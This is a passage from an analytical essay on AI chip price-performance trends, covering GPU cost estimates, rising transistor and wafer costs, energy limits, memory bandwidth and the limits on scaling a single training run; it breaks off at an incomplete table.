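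Higher prices offset a good part of the gain in speed. FP16 operations per dollar rose 41% a year, and FP32 operations per dollar rose 31%. The MIT researchers didn't adjust for inflation, and doing so would add roughly three percentage points to each figure. They could find prices for only 68 of the 102 GPUs, because Nvidia usually negotiates with large customers and doesn't publish a price for its best chips.

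Memory bandwidth per dollar has risen far more slowly than operations per dollar. It rose 8% a year across all the GPUs with known prices, but only 5.6% a year counting only the fastest GPU of each year, a rate at which it takes nearly 13 years to double. High-bandwidth memory made chips much faster at moving data but also more expensive, and the two effects almost cancelled out. Across the whole sample, the highest FP16 performance is about 6,400 times the lowest, while the highest memory bandwidth is only 100 times the lowest.

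Memory bandwidth usually limits inference on a few requests at a time, so the cost of such inference has fallen far more slowly than the headline figures suggest, except where companies could use numbers with fewer bits.

Among each year's fastest GPUs, FP16 performance per watt of rated power rose 55% a year, faster than performance per dollar, which rose about 38%. Buying the chip therefore makes up a larger share of the cost of computation than it used to. Owners of old GPUs still have a reason to replace them, because new ones do much more computation with the same electricity.

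### What buyers paid from 2023 to 2025

The studies above treat each chip model as one data point, regardless of how many were sold. For its August 2026 estimate, Epoch AI instead added up the computing power of all the AI chips sold each quarter, weighting operations by the number of bits, and divided the total by what buyers spent on the chips. The result is the average value buyers got, rather than the best value on offer.

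That average rose 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. Until mid-2024 it grew only about 6% a year, because most of the money went to Nvidia's H100 and the closely related H200, which accounted for 71% of spending in the third quarter of 2024. The average then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. By the last quarter of 2025, Blackwell's GB200 and GB300 accounted for 79% of about $60 billion in spending.

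Almost all of the improvement came from this switch. Epoch AI assumes that the price of an H100 fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, and it holds the price of every other chip constant, so the average can hardly change until a new chip arrives. A trend drawn from a three-year window that begins with one generation and ends with the next is unreliable, and it depends a good deal on the start and end dates. Comparing only the first quarter with the last gives growth of about 40% a year instead of 49%.

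Export rules also affected the average. Nvidia designed the H20 to meet American limits on sales to China, and it offered only about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. Buyers spent $4.4 billion on it in the first quarter of 2025. Without those purchases, the average for that quarter would have been about 9% higher. H20 sales later collapsed, which made hardware progress look a little faster than it was.

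Epoch AI estimates a 37-fold gain between the P100 of 2016 and the GB300 nine years later. That is also 49% a year, which gives some reassurance that the figure is not a fluke. The burst since mid-2024 looks like the usual jump to a new generation after a flat stretch, and it gives little reason to think that progress has sped up.

### Why the estimates differ

The choice of number format affects the estimated rate most. In estimates from 2019 that Epoch AI reprints, Asya Bergal of AI Impacts found that price-performance took 14.7 years to rise tenfold in FP32 (17% a year), 10 years in FP16 (26%), and 6.1 years in FP16 when she counted combined multiply-and-add operations (46%). She had only nine data points for each year-by-year record of the best value, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but the MIT study shows the same pattern with far more chips. Epoch AI's 2022 study found no significant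 difference between FP16 and FP32, though it had FP16 figures for only 91 GPUs and the uncertainty was wide.

Part of the higher FP16 rate is a one-time gain. Nvidia's chips had no circuits for FP16 before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used FP32 figures for the earlier ones. The new format and the first tensor cores then raised performance about tenfold within a few years. A straight trend line fitted to the whole period spreads that jump evenly over 18 years.

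Mixing consumer and datacenter chips matters less than their different prices might lead one to expect, because the two kinds have improved at similar rates. FP32 performance per dollar rose 31% a year for Nvidia's datacenter GPUs in the MIT study, and 30% to 33% a year in Epoch AI's broader collections. In 2023 Nvidia's RTX 4090, a card for video games, cost $1,600 and performed 83 trillion FP32 operations per second without its tensor cores, while an H100 cost about $30,600 and performed 67 trillion. The gaming card therefore offered about 24 times as much FP32 performance per dollar. AI companies pay more for the H100 because it has much faster memory and is far better at working with thousands of other chips.

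Estimates of growth in performance per dollar tend to be slightly lower when they include only the best-value or fastest chips. Epoch AI's best-value GPUs improved 26% a year, compared with 33% for all GPUs. In the MIT study, FP16 performance per dollar rose about 38% a year for the fastest GPUs and 41% for the full range, because prices rose faster for the top GPUs. Chip selection explains some of the gap between AI Impacts and Epoch AI, since AI Impacts looked only at the best value available. On Epoch AI's best-value measure, a tenfold gain takes 9.8 years, just outside AI Impacts' range of 10 to 16 years.

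Two estimates can also differ because they define price differently. Epoch AI counts Google's and Amazon's chips at production cost, so its average performance per dollar would rise if a larger share of spending went to those chips, even if no chip got better. So far the effect is small, because Google's TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 together accounted for only about $3 billion of the $60 billion spent in the last quarter of 2025.

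Some people think that all of these time windows are too short. Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* charts computation per dollar across the twentieth century, from mechanical calculators to microchips, and shows the growth rate itself rising over time. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023) extends the chart to 2023 and argues that each technology starts slowly, accelerates and flattens out before another takes over. If so, a study of GPUs alone would capture only the flattening. The essay estimated that price-performance was doubling every 0.93 years and might rise about a thousandfold by 2030, compared with tenfold under an ordinary exponential trend.

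The recovery after the 1970s supports the point about new technologies, but the forecast is much weaker. Its author fitted the curve by eye and had no independent reason to expect that shape. A former chip designer replied that growth had been slowing, because in Wikipedia's list of the cheapest systems, a hundredfold gain took six years up to 2003, then nine years, then eleven. A thousandfold gain in seven years would also require growth of about 170% a year. Epoch AI measured 49% a year for 2023 to 2025, and growth reached only about 100% a year even in the fastest stretch, as Blackwell chips took over.

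### Which comparisons show a slowdown

The table gives the main estimates as growth in performance per dollar.

| What the estimate measures | Period | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers of all kinds, standard operations | 1940–2001 | 55% | Nordhaus |
| Several long-run series, mostly CPUs | about 1990–2015 | 78% | AI Impacts |
| CPUs, average of four benchmarks | 2000–2005 | 57% | Coyle and Hampton |
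| CPUs, average of four benchmarks | 2005–2015 | 23% | Coyle and Hampton |
| CPUs, average of four benchmarks | 2015–2022 | 3% | Coyle and Hampton |
| Best-value GPUs, FP32 | about 2011–2017 | 15–26% | AI Impacts |
| All GPUs, FP32 | 2006–2021 | 33% | Epoch AI |
| The same GPUs, first part | 2006–2015 | 39% | Coyle and Hampton |
| The same GPUs, second part | from 2015 | 21% | Coyle and Hampton |
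| Nvidia datacenter GPUs, FP32 | 2007–2025 | 31% | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| Nvidia datacenter GPUs, FP16 | 2007–2025 | 41% | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| Nvidia datacenter GPUs, memory bandwidth | 2007–2025 | 8% | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| AI chips sold, weighted by bits | 2023–2025 | 49% | Epoch AI |

The evidence for a slowdown is strongest for CPUs, because Coyle and Hampton applied the same method to the same family of benchmarks throughout. It is also fairly strong for FP32 on GPUs after 2015, although chip makers had shifted their focus away from FP32. The fall from 78% to about 20% a year that AI Impacts reported reflects both a real slowdown and a change in what was measured, so it is not a reliable estimate of how much progress slowed.

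Growth in the price-performance of AI chips shows no clear slowdown since GPUs became useful for general computing in about 2006. For low-precision arithmetic, price-performance has risen by 40% to 50% a year over the past decade or two, and the latest three years are in line with that. This is still well below the roughly 80% a year of the 1980s and 1990s, and unlike those earlier gains, it depends on users accepting less precise arithmetic. The gain has been about 30% a year for users who need 32-bit numbers, and less than 10% a year for those limited by memory bandwidth.

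### Purchase prices and market prices

All of these series divide performance by the price of a chip. But many users rent chips by the hour from cloud companies instead of buying them, and the rent depends on demand.

In an ordinary market, a better chip lowers the rent of older ones. At the end of 2025, a GB300 offered 2.3 times as much peak computation per dollar as an H100. If anyone could rent a GB300 at a price that reflected its cost, an H100 that cost $26,000 would be worth only about $11,000 to a buyer who cared only about peak operations. The H100's rent would fall accordingly, so users who kept renting old chips would also benefit from the new ones.

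In 2026 rents rose instead, both for the H100 and for the newer B200. Customers who couldn't get enough new chips bid for whatever was available, so owners could charge more even for the H100, a four-year-old design. If the rent on a chip rises by a quarter, each dollar buys a fifth less computation. Epoch AI's series would not show these increases, because it ends in 2025, uses one typical purchase price for most chips and leaves out spot prices (what buyers pay for immediate delivery).

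Cloud rents have responded to competition before. Coyle and Hampton tracked what Amazon charged British customers for two popular classes of cloud computer, adjusted for inflation and hardware speed. Prices fell fastest in late 2013, around the time a competitor entered the market, and more slowly from the mid-2010s on. Rents can also start far above the cost of the hardware. AI Impacts estimated that renting computation in 2015 cost about a hundred times as much as getting it from the cheapest hardware. In the two and a half years to October 2017, the hourly price of one large Amazon machine, for a customer who paid three years in advance, fell by almost half, from $1.17 to $0.62. That fall mostly narrowed the large gap between rents and hardware costs, so it is weak evidence of how fast chips were improving.

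At the same time, memory became scarcer because demand from AI datacenters exceeded what manufacturers could make. Del Sozzo and colleagues warn that the resulting rise in prices could slow AI development. Memory prices climbed steeply in 2026. Higher prices affect newer AI chips more than older ones because the newer chips carry much more memory. The original H100 has 80 gigabytes and the B300 has 270, so the same increase in the price of a gigabyte adds more than three times as many dollars to the cost of a B300, although the B300 also has far more computing power over which to spread that cost. Memory bandwidth per dollar was already improving more slowly than the chips' other capabilities, at 5.6% a year, and higher memory prices could easily cancel that gain.

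Whether a rise in manufacturing costs affects buyers depends partly on the seller's margin, the share of the price left after paying for production. A commenter on *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* compared the accounts of several chip companies. In the year to January 2024, Nvidia had revenue of $61 billion and spent $17 billion on making and delivering its products, a margin of about 72%. In 2023, AMD had revenue of $23 billion and equivalent costs of $12 billion, a margin of about 48%.

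By these figures, Nvidia's prices would have been a little over half what they were if it had accepted AMD's margin, and its customers would have got almost 1.9 times as much computation per dollar. At 49% a year, engineers need about a year and a half to deliver the same gain. The comparison is crude, since both companies sell many different products and pay for research out of the margin. Nvidia spent $9 billion on research that year, and a company that couldn't afford this would presumably design worse chips.

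Nvidia's margins are high enough that it could pay more for memory without raising its prices, at least for a while, but it has little reason to hold prices down while customers are queueing. When chips are scarce, the seller can charge what the most eager buyers will pay, and a cheaper manufacturing process raises profits before it lowers prices. The 23% yearly rise in the launch price of Nvidia's fastest GPUs must reflect some mixture of more silicon, more memory and more profit, which the MIT researchers could not separate.

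Large margins also attract competitors. Google and its manufacturing partner Broadcom have begun selling TPUs directly to outside customers, who previously could only rent them. These customers will pay more than Google pays for its own supply, so a data series that includes their purchases will show TPUs becoming worse value, even though the customers will spend less than they would at Nvidia's prices. If the competition forces Nvidia to cut its prices, users will get a real but one-time gain.

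## What makes further gains harder: manufacturing cost, heat and data movement

Competition can cut a chip's price only down to the cost of making it, and that cost no longer falls the way it used to. Transistors made with the newest processes are probably getting more expensive. The heat from each operation and the time it takes to move data to the circuits that need it also make further gains harder. Slow memory already limits inference, and communication between chips will start to limit the largest training runs around 2028 if those runs keep growing at their recent pace. The physical limits on energy per operation are unlikely to hold back progress before the 2030s, although supplying the electricity is already a problem.

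### What a transistor costs

A chip maker processes silicon in round wafers 300 millimetres across, then cuts each wafer into dies.

cost per transistor = wafer price ÷ (dies per wafer × yield × transistors per die)

Each new process node (a generation of manufacturing, such as N5, N3 and N2 at the Taiwanese company TSMC) fits more transistors on a die but costs more per wafer. Transistors get cheaper only if the number of working transistors on a wafer rises faster than the wafer's price. That number depends partly on yield, the share of dies that work.

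Transistor density used to rise much faster than wafer prices. HWCooling's *TSMC's 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive* lists estimated prices of $2,000 for a 90-nanometre wafer in 2004 and $3,000 for a 28-nanometre one in 2014, while density rose about sixfold between those nodes. Estimated prices then climbed to $10,000 for a 7-nanometre wafer in 2018, $16,000 for N5 in 2020 and $18,000 to $20,000 for N3. Press reports put N2 at about $30,000 and A16, the node after it, at up to $45,000.

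Live in the Future's *TSMC's 2nm Wafers Cost $30,000 Each* uses peak densities of 292 million transistors per square millimetre for TSMC's N3 process and 359 million for N2. A wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres.

- **N3:** a full wafer holds about 20,600 billion transistors. At $20,000 per wafer, a billion transistors cost $0.97.
- **N2:** a full wafer holds about 25,300 billion. At $30,000, a billion cost $1.18.

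The wafer price rises by 50% and the number of transistors by only 23%, so each transistor costs 22% more. Calculated the same way, the cost per transistor fell by 31% to 44% at each of the three steps from 90 to 28 nanometres.

TSMC doesn't publish its prices, and reports of its 2nm wafer price disagree. *TSMC's 2nm wafer prices hit $30,000 as SRAM yields reportedly hit 90%* (Sims) puts the increase over N3 at about 66%. A later report in PhoneArena put it at only 10% to 20%, for a price of $22,000 to $24,000 per wafer. The density gain is also uncertain, with estimates from 15% to 23%. The table shows how much the answer depends on both.

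| Rise in wafer price, N3 to N2 | Change in cost per transistor if density rises 23% | Change if density rises 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −11% | −4% |
| 20% | −2% | +4% |
| 50% | +22% | +30% |
| 66% | +35% | +44% |

Even in the best case, the saving is much smaller than those of the 2000s. Many articles repeat the $30,000 figure, including one from the trade site Design & Reuse, but most rely on the same few press reports, so the repetition adds little evidence.

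These calculations leave out yield, which matters most for AI chips because they are so large. If defects land at random, the chance that a chip has none falls exponentially with its area. With an average of one defect per ten square centimetres, 90% of phone chips measuring one square centimetre would be free of defects, compared with only 45% of AI chips measuring eight square centimetres. Chip makers can still sell many of the defective chips by switching off the faulty cores.

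Yield helps to explain why Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, estimates much higher costs: about $5.40 per billion transistors on a large AI die at N5, and about $11 at A16. The model is proprietary, and Bajarin's firm sells the full report, which includes its views on chip stocks, to subscribers. Bajarin presents the rise in cost as a stronger claim than the exact figures.

The N5 figure can be reproduced from Nvidia's H100, which TSMC makes on a variant of N5. The chip has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, or about 98 million per square millimetre, compared with a peak of 171 million for that node. About 63 whole dies of that size fit on a $16,000 wafer, so a billion transistors cost about $3.20 if every die works and $5.40 if 59% do.

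The A16 figure is harder to check. An A16 wafer reportedly costs 2.8 times as much as an N5 wafer, so if the cost per transistor doubles, each wafer must hold about 40% more working transistors. That would be a poor result, because peak density roughly doubled between N5 and N2. Even if A16 were no denser than N2, peak densities would imply that the cost per transistor has risen by only about a third since N5. Large AI dies could do worse than peak density suggests, partly because on-chip memory has shrunk less than other circuits, but Bajarin's $11 looks like a fairly pessimistic estimate.

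Other analysts agree that steady reductions in transistor cost have ended. Hutcheson, who championed Moore's law for over forty years, now considers it dead as a way to cut costs, because the cost of each unit of wafer area is rising faster than density (*Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law*, 2025). Data from Milind Shah, a Google engineer cited by Live in the Future, show that the cost per transistor has been flat or rising since about 2012. The website's own table instead shows a fall of 65% between 28 nanometres and N3, probably in part because peak densities exaggerate what real chips achieve. The evidence that steady cost reductions have ended is strong, but the size of the increase at N2 and A16 is still uncertain.

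### Factories and researchers

Wafer prices have risen partly because factories cost more. According to Bajarin, capacity for 50,000 wafers a month cost roughly $16 billion at N5 and costs an estimated $28 billion to $30 billion at N2 and A16. Manufacturers could reuse 60% to 70% of their equipment at the last major transition, but they can reuse far less now. N2 introduced transistors whose gates wrap all the way around the channel, and A16 moves the power wiring to the back of the wafer, so both need new machines.

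A factory of that size produces 3 million wafers if it runs at full capacity for five years, so the investment comes to about $5,300 per wafer at N5 and $9,300 to $10,000 at the newer nodes. The difference explains roughly 30% of the reported rise in price from $16,000 to $30,000. Some of the rest comes from more processing steps and materials, and some from profit. TSMC reported a record gross margin of 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026, so it could charge much less for a wafer if a competitor forced it to.

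Designing a chip has become more expensive too. HWCooling reports that developing and preparing one for N2 could cost up to $725 million. That would be $725 per chip for a company that sells a million and $7.25 per chip for one that sells 100 million. High-volume phone makers and sellers of very expensive AI chips can afford this, but companies with cheaper or less popular products have good reason to stay on older nodes.

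*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues, finds that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Because density kept growing at a roughly constant rate, research productivity, defined as the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers, must have fallen to about an eighteenth of its earlier level. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) gives the decline as 6.8% a year, which halves productivity every ten years. By this measure, the research staff of the early 1970s would now need about 36 years to double density, which used to take them two.

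Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to treating exponential growth as the natural baseline. After 25 doublings, chips were more than 30 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, and the next doubling would add as much density as all the earlier ones together, so it's hardly surprising that it takes more people. This is a fair criticism of the phrase "harder to find", but it doesn't help anyone relying on continued exponential growth. Companies kept density growing at a constant rate by expanding research by about 7% a year, and if they stop expanding it, density growth should slow.

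### Why AI chips still improve per dollar

Transistors have barely become cheaper, but AI chips have kept delivering more operations per dollar, mainly because each transistor now does more work. The K20X of 2012 performed about 560 FP32 operations per second per transistor, while the H100, ten years later, performs about 12,400 in FP16. A faster clock, shorter number formats and tensor cores together multiplied the output of each transistor by 22, or 36% a year. A dollar of silicon would therefore have bought 36% more operations each year even if the cost per transistor had not changed.

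If the cost per transistor doubled over six years instead, that gain would fall to about 21% a year. The effect on buyers would be smaller, because silicon is a minor part of the price. The H100's transistors cost about $430 at Bajarin's N5 cost and would cost $880 at the A16 cost, while the chip sold for $26,000 to $30,000. Memory, packaging, research and Nvidia's margin make up nearly all the rest, so the total price could still fall or rise a lot for other reasons.

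A new node also reduces power use. Live in the Future estimates that an N2 chip uses 25% to 30% less power than an N3 chip with the same performance. Bajarin argues that AI customers are the first large group able to pay for this improvement despite the rising cost per transistor, and that without them chip makers might have slowed down drastically.

Designers still have some room to get more out of each transistor. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) calculates that the H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle. A 16-bit multiplier alone needs roughly 4,800. Even if only a third of the chip's transistors serve 16-bit arithmetic, that is still about ten times as many as the multiplication requires. But some of the extra transistors hold data and control the calculation, so designers can't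 remove them all. As designers reduce the excess, the cost of each transistor will matter more.

### The lower limits on energy

Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing information. When a circuit resets a bit to zero, two possible earlier states (zero and one) lead to the same result, and the lost distinction has to leave the circuit as heat. Rolf Landauer of IBM showed in 1961 that this heat is at least

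energy per erased bit = *kT* ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature, or 300 kelvin, the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Current chips are far from this limit. An H100 that performs 10¹⁵ FP16 operations per second at 700 watts uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, roughly 250 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing a bit. Rubin uses about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per four-bit operation, including each GPU's share of cooling and networking, which is still 25 million times the minimum.

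A real circuit could never reach the theoretical minimum energy, because one operation switches many transistors and each needs a safety margin against random errors. Ho and colleagues estimated how energy-efficient chips could become using CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all processors. CMOS stores each bit as electric charge, and the energy of that charge turns into heat when the bit changes. Their estimate included the energy lost in the transistors and in the wires between them.

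- **Transistors.** Reliable switching should need between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules. A simple four-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, of which around a tenth switch at any one time. Allowing for control circuits, Ho and colleagues assumed 30 to 3,000 switches per operation.
- **Wires.** The energy is the wire's capacitance per unit of length, times its length, times the number of wires, times the square of the voltage. Capacitance per unit of length has hardly changed since at least 2007, so most of the savings would have to come from shorter wires and lower voltages.

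They drew random values from the plausible ranges and got a typical result of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. If a 16-bit operation needs 16 times as much energy as a four-bit one, as they assumed, chips could become about 207 times more efficient than the H100. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, or a range of about 40 to 1,000 times.

This estimate depends heavily on voltage. Chips run at about 0.7 volts, and studies of small circuits find the lowest energy per operation at around 0.2 volts. Going that low would cut the energy lost in wires by a factor of 12. But other researchers think practical chips need at least 0.5 volts to carry enough current, which would only halve the loss. Transistors also switch much more slowly at very low voltages, so the same work would require more chips.

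The remaining factor of 207 is about 7.7 doublings in operations per joule. Koomey's law describes the growth of this measure, which doubled about every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 and about every 2.7 years afterwards, once Dennard scaling was failing. At the slower rate, chips would reach the estimated limit 21 years after the H100's release in 2022. At the 55% a year that Nvidia's fastest GPUs have recently achieved in FP16, they would reach it about 12 years after that release. If the true limit is one standard deviation lower and the fast rate continues, they could reach it in the early 2030s.

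Electricity costs also limit how cheap computation can become. Ho and colleagues calculated that running an H100 at full power for five years costs about $3,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, while the chip itself costs $30,000. Cheaper chips can therefore still save owners a lot of money, but electricity would become the larger expense if chip prices fell more than tenfold and efficiency did not improve.

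Moving data takes much more energy than doing arithmetic on it. Reading one bit from a chip's external memory takes about 5 picojoules, so reading a 16-bit number takes about 80 picojoules, more than a hundred times what the H100 uses for a 16-bit operation at peak. A program that fetches a new number for every operation therefore uses most of its energy and time moving data.

### When a chip waits for memory

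The number of operations a program performs for each byte it fetches is its arithmetic intensity. TrendForce's *Memory Wall Bottleneck* (2026) describes the standard formula, known as the roofline model:

achievable speed = the smaller of (peak speed) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

An H100 chip can perform about 2,000 trillion eight-bit operations per second and read 3.35 trillion bytes per second from its memory. So a program has to do about 600 operations for each byte it reads to use the chip's full computing speed.

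If the program multiplies two square matrices with *n* rows and *n* columns, it performs 2*n*³ operations. With one byte per number, reading two matrices and writing one moves 3*n*² bytes. The arithmetic intensity is therefore 2*n*/3 operations per byte, so the program reuses each number more often when the matrices are larger. At *n* = 256 the intensity is only 171, and the H100 can run at no more than 29% of its peak. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculate that memory traffic no longer limits the chip once *n* reaches about 896.

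Shorter numbers use less bandwidth, which has partly made up for slow memory. Nvidia's B200 can perform 9,000 trillion four-bit operations and read 8 trillion bytes per second, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. It therefore needs 1,125 operations per byte to stay busy, but each byte now holds two numbers. If the result also uses four-bit numbers, the smallest matrix that achieves this has about 840 rows, slightly fewer than on the H100. Rubin also uses four-bit numbers but can perform far more operations per byte read, which raises the minimum to nearly 1,400 rows.

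Memory bandwidth is harder to add than arithmetic, because arithmetic circuits can fill a chip's whole area while the wires to memory have to leave through its edges. High-bandwidth memory helps by connecting each stack of memory chips with more than a thousand of these wires, and the newest version, HBM4, doubles the number to 2,048. But stacking lowers the yield, because one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each layer has a 99% chance of surviving assembly, 89% of 12-layer stacks work and 85% of 16-layer ones.

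The shortage of bandwidth matters most when a model generates text. A chip can process all the tokens of a prompt together, but it has to generate the answer one token at a time. Batching requests lets the chip read the parameters once for many users, but for every new token it must also read each user's separate record of the conversation. Batching doesn't reduce this second kind of reading, which grows as conversations get longer.

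Memory also has a delay, or latency, before the first byte arrives. Bandwidth has risen two- to threefold with each generation of GPU, but latency hasn't improved at all, according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*. When operators spread a model over many chips to answer faster, network delays also matter. In Epoch AI's model of inference costs, the maximum speed at which chips can generate text grows only with the cube root of their memory bandwidth, so eight times the bandwidth would only double the speed.

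Total inference capacity has nevertheless grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through a task in many steps, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for eight-bit computing power. The capacity estimate accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Chip makers seem to have eased the memory and communication bottleneck for this kind of work faster than the peak ratings would suggest, at least during that year.

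### How far one training run can spread

A larger training run needs more GPUs to finish in the same time. In each training step, the GPUs process a batch of text, calculate how every parameter should change, and combine their results before the next step begins. As the number of GPUs rises, each does less arithmetic before they have to combine results again.

The simplest way to divide the work is to give each GPU a different part of the batch. Each GPU then receives about two numbers per parameter at each step, regardless of the number of GPUs. Doubling the number of GPUs while keeping the same batch halves the arithmetic each one does but not the data it receives, so with enough GPUs, each one spends most of its time waiting for data.

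Developers can also split each matrix between GPUs, or give different layers of the model to different GPUs. Splitting matrices makes them smaller, so the GPUs again end up waiting for memory. Splitting layers creates an assembly line in which later GPUs wait for earlier ones. With eight stages and a batch cut into eight pieces, a simple schedule leaves the GPUs idle 47% of the time. Better schedules can remove nearly all of this idle time but still require cutting the batch into many small pieces.

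Developers could give every GPU more to do by using a bigger batch, the sample of text used to estimate how to adjust the parameters at each step. Once the batch is large enough to give a clear estimate, more text adds little. Beyond this critical batch size, training takes almost as many steps as before, and much of the extra computation is wasted.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated how these constraints combine, to find how large a three-month training run can get before utilisation falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. For H100s in servers of eight, this happens at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 7 × 10²⁸ for models that use only some of their parameters for each token. The older A100 has a slightly higher limit of 3 × 10²⁸ because, as Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* explains, memory and links improved less than arithmetic speed from the A100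 to the H100.

Developers who accept low utilisation can go further, until they reach a limit that extra GPUs can't change. Suppose a model has 100 layers. Each layer needs two matrix multiplications in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, all in sequence, so a training step involves 400 of them. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that each takes at least 9 microseconds, including communication, so a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.

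About 2.2 billion such steps fit into three months. With 4 million tokens per batch, that is nearly 9 × 10¹⁵ tokens. By a common rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that would suit a model with 4.4 × 10¹⁴ parameters. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the run is limited to about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, however many GPUs it uses.

Faster links would raise the efficient limit by very different amounts, depending on what engineers improve. The figures below are for models that use all their parameters for each token.

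| Hardware | Largest efficient three-month run |
|---|---|
| H100s in servers of eight | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Same, with a tenth of the latency | 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Same, with the fast links inside a server extended to all GPUs | 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ FLOP |

Assumptions about training matter even more. The baseline assumes that the critical batch size grows with the sixth root of training compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek found that it grew with roughly the cube root, which would raise the efficient limit from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider this rather optimistic, but the estimates differ by five orders of magnitude because they depend on a growth rate that was poorly known. Models with fewer, wider layers would also raise the limit, because they need fewer operations in sequence.

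Longer runs also raise the limit. In the simplified calculation, it grows with the square of the run's length, so a year-long run could be 16 times as large as a three-month one. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* finds that runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year and could last a full year by about 2029, but are unlikely to get longer than that.

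The largest training run Epoch AI lists is Grok 4, from 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP around the end of 2027. Today's hardware can probably support somewhat larger runs than that, because racks such as the NVL72 link 72 GPUs at high speed instead of eight. But newer GPUs also compute faster, so they need faster links.

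The simulation is optimistic in other ways. It assumes that GPUs never fail, although the much smaller Beam run had to recover from 103 interruptions. It also mostly ignores the layout of the network. *MLSYSIM* (2026) treats layout as a separate limit, because a cluster with fast links at every GPU can still have too little capacity between its two halves.

Developers may be unable to afford larger training runs before latency makes them impractical. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost more than a trillion dollars at 2024 H100 rental prices. By the same arithmetic, a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would cost more than $20 billion. So the loss of efficiency could begin to matter this decade, but the absolute limit near 10³¹ FLOP almost certainly won't.

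### What new technology could change

A 2022 industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues used projected that the spacing between transistor gates would shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037. Chip makers therefore plan to put one transistor on top of another, probably in the 2030s. This could nearly double density, but transistors will get cheaper only if a stacked wafer costs less than twice as much to process as an unstacked one. Stacking also produces more heat in the same area.

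New lithography machines can print finer lines in one exposure where older ones need several. This saves processing steps, but the machines cost far more. The latest ones from the Dutch company ASML also expose only half the usual area, so designers of the largest AI dies have to split each die into smaller ones or join two exposures precisely. The new machines will most likely slow the rise in cost per transistor.

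Optical links look more useful for AI in the near future. Signals in glass fibre hardly fade over the length of a datacenter, so engineers could extend fast connections well beyond a single rack. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulation, extending these connections to every GPU raises the efficient limit about 20-fold. But optical links can't remove the delay, because light in fibre travels only about 180 metres in 0.9 microseconds, the whole time available for each matrix multiplication in the low-latency scenario. Training across distant sites would therefore need methods that exchange results between sites less often. Developers already use more than one cluster for some runs, including those for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

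Reversible computing could go below both Landauer's limit and the floor that Ho and colleagues estimated. A reversible circuit keeps enough information to run its calculation backwards, so it doesn't have to erase bits. It also recovers most of the energy in its wires and transistors instead of turning it into heat, which requires moving charge gradually. In an ideal reversible circuit, running at half the speed roughly halves the energy lost per operation.

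That is a bad trade at current prices. Based on the H100's figures, an owner who ran two chips at half speed instead of one at full speed would save about $1,500 in electricity over five years but spend another $30,000 on the second chip. Reversible computing would make economic sense only if chips became much cheaper or electricity much scarcer, and engineers would first have to redesign the circuits from scratch.

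## How faster hardware turns a known algorithm into an advantage over people

Slower hardware progress matters most directly when programmers already know how to solve a problem and are only waiting for a fast or cheap enough machine. Computer chess was in roughly that position from 1950, when the mathematician Claude Shannon described how a program could play, until 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion. How long such a wait lasts depends on how far machines fall short and how quickly they improve. The benefit users get from a faster machine depends on the kind of problem and is often surprisingly small.

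### How long the wait lasts

Suppose a known algorithm needs *W* operations to do a job. A machine that performs *S* operations per second finishes in *W* ÷ *S* seconds, so it is faster than a person once *W* ÷ *S* is less than the time the person needs. It is cheaper once *W* operations cost less than the person's wage for the job.

These two thresholds can be far apart. An H100 and its electricity cost about 75 cents an hour over five years. If it runs at 40% of a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, it performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour. Take a job that occupies a person for one hour at a wage of $30. One chip wins on time if the algorithm needs fewer than 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, but it wins on cost up to about 6 × 10¹⁹, because $30 pays for 40 hours of chip time. An owner who can split the work among 40 chips gets the answer within the hour for the same money. (Servers, staff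 and buildings would add to the bill.)

If the algorithm needs a thousand times more than that, the machine costs $30,000 for a $30 job. Splitting the work among more chips doesn't help with cost, so users have to wait for better price-performance:

years to wait = log(shortfall) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

| Growth in price-performance | Thousandfold shortfall | Millionfold shortfall |
|---|---|---|
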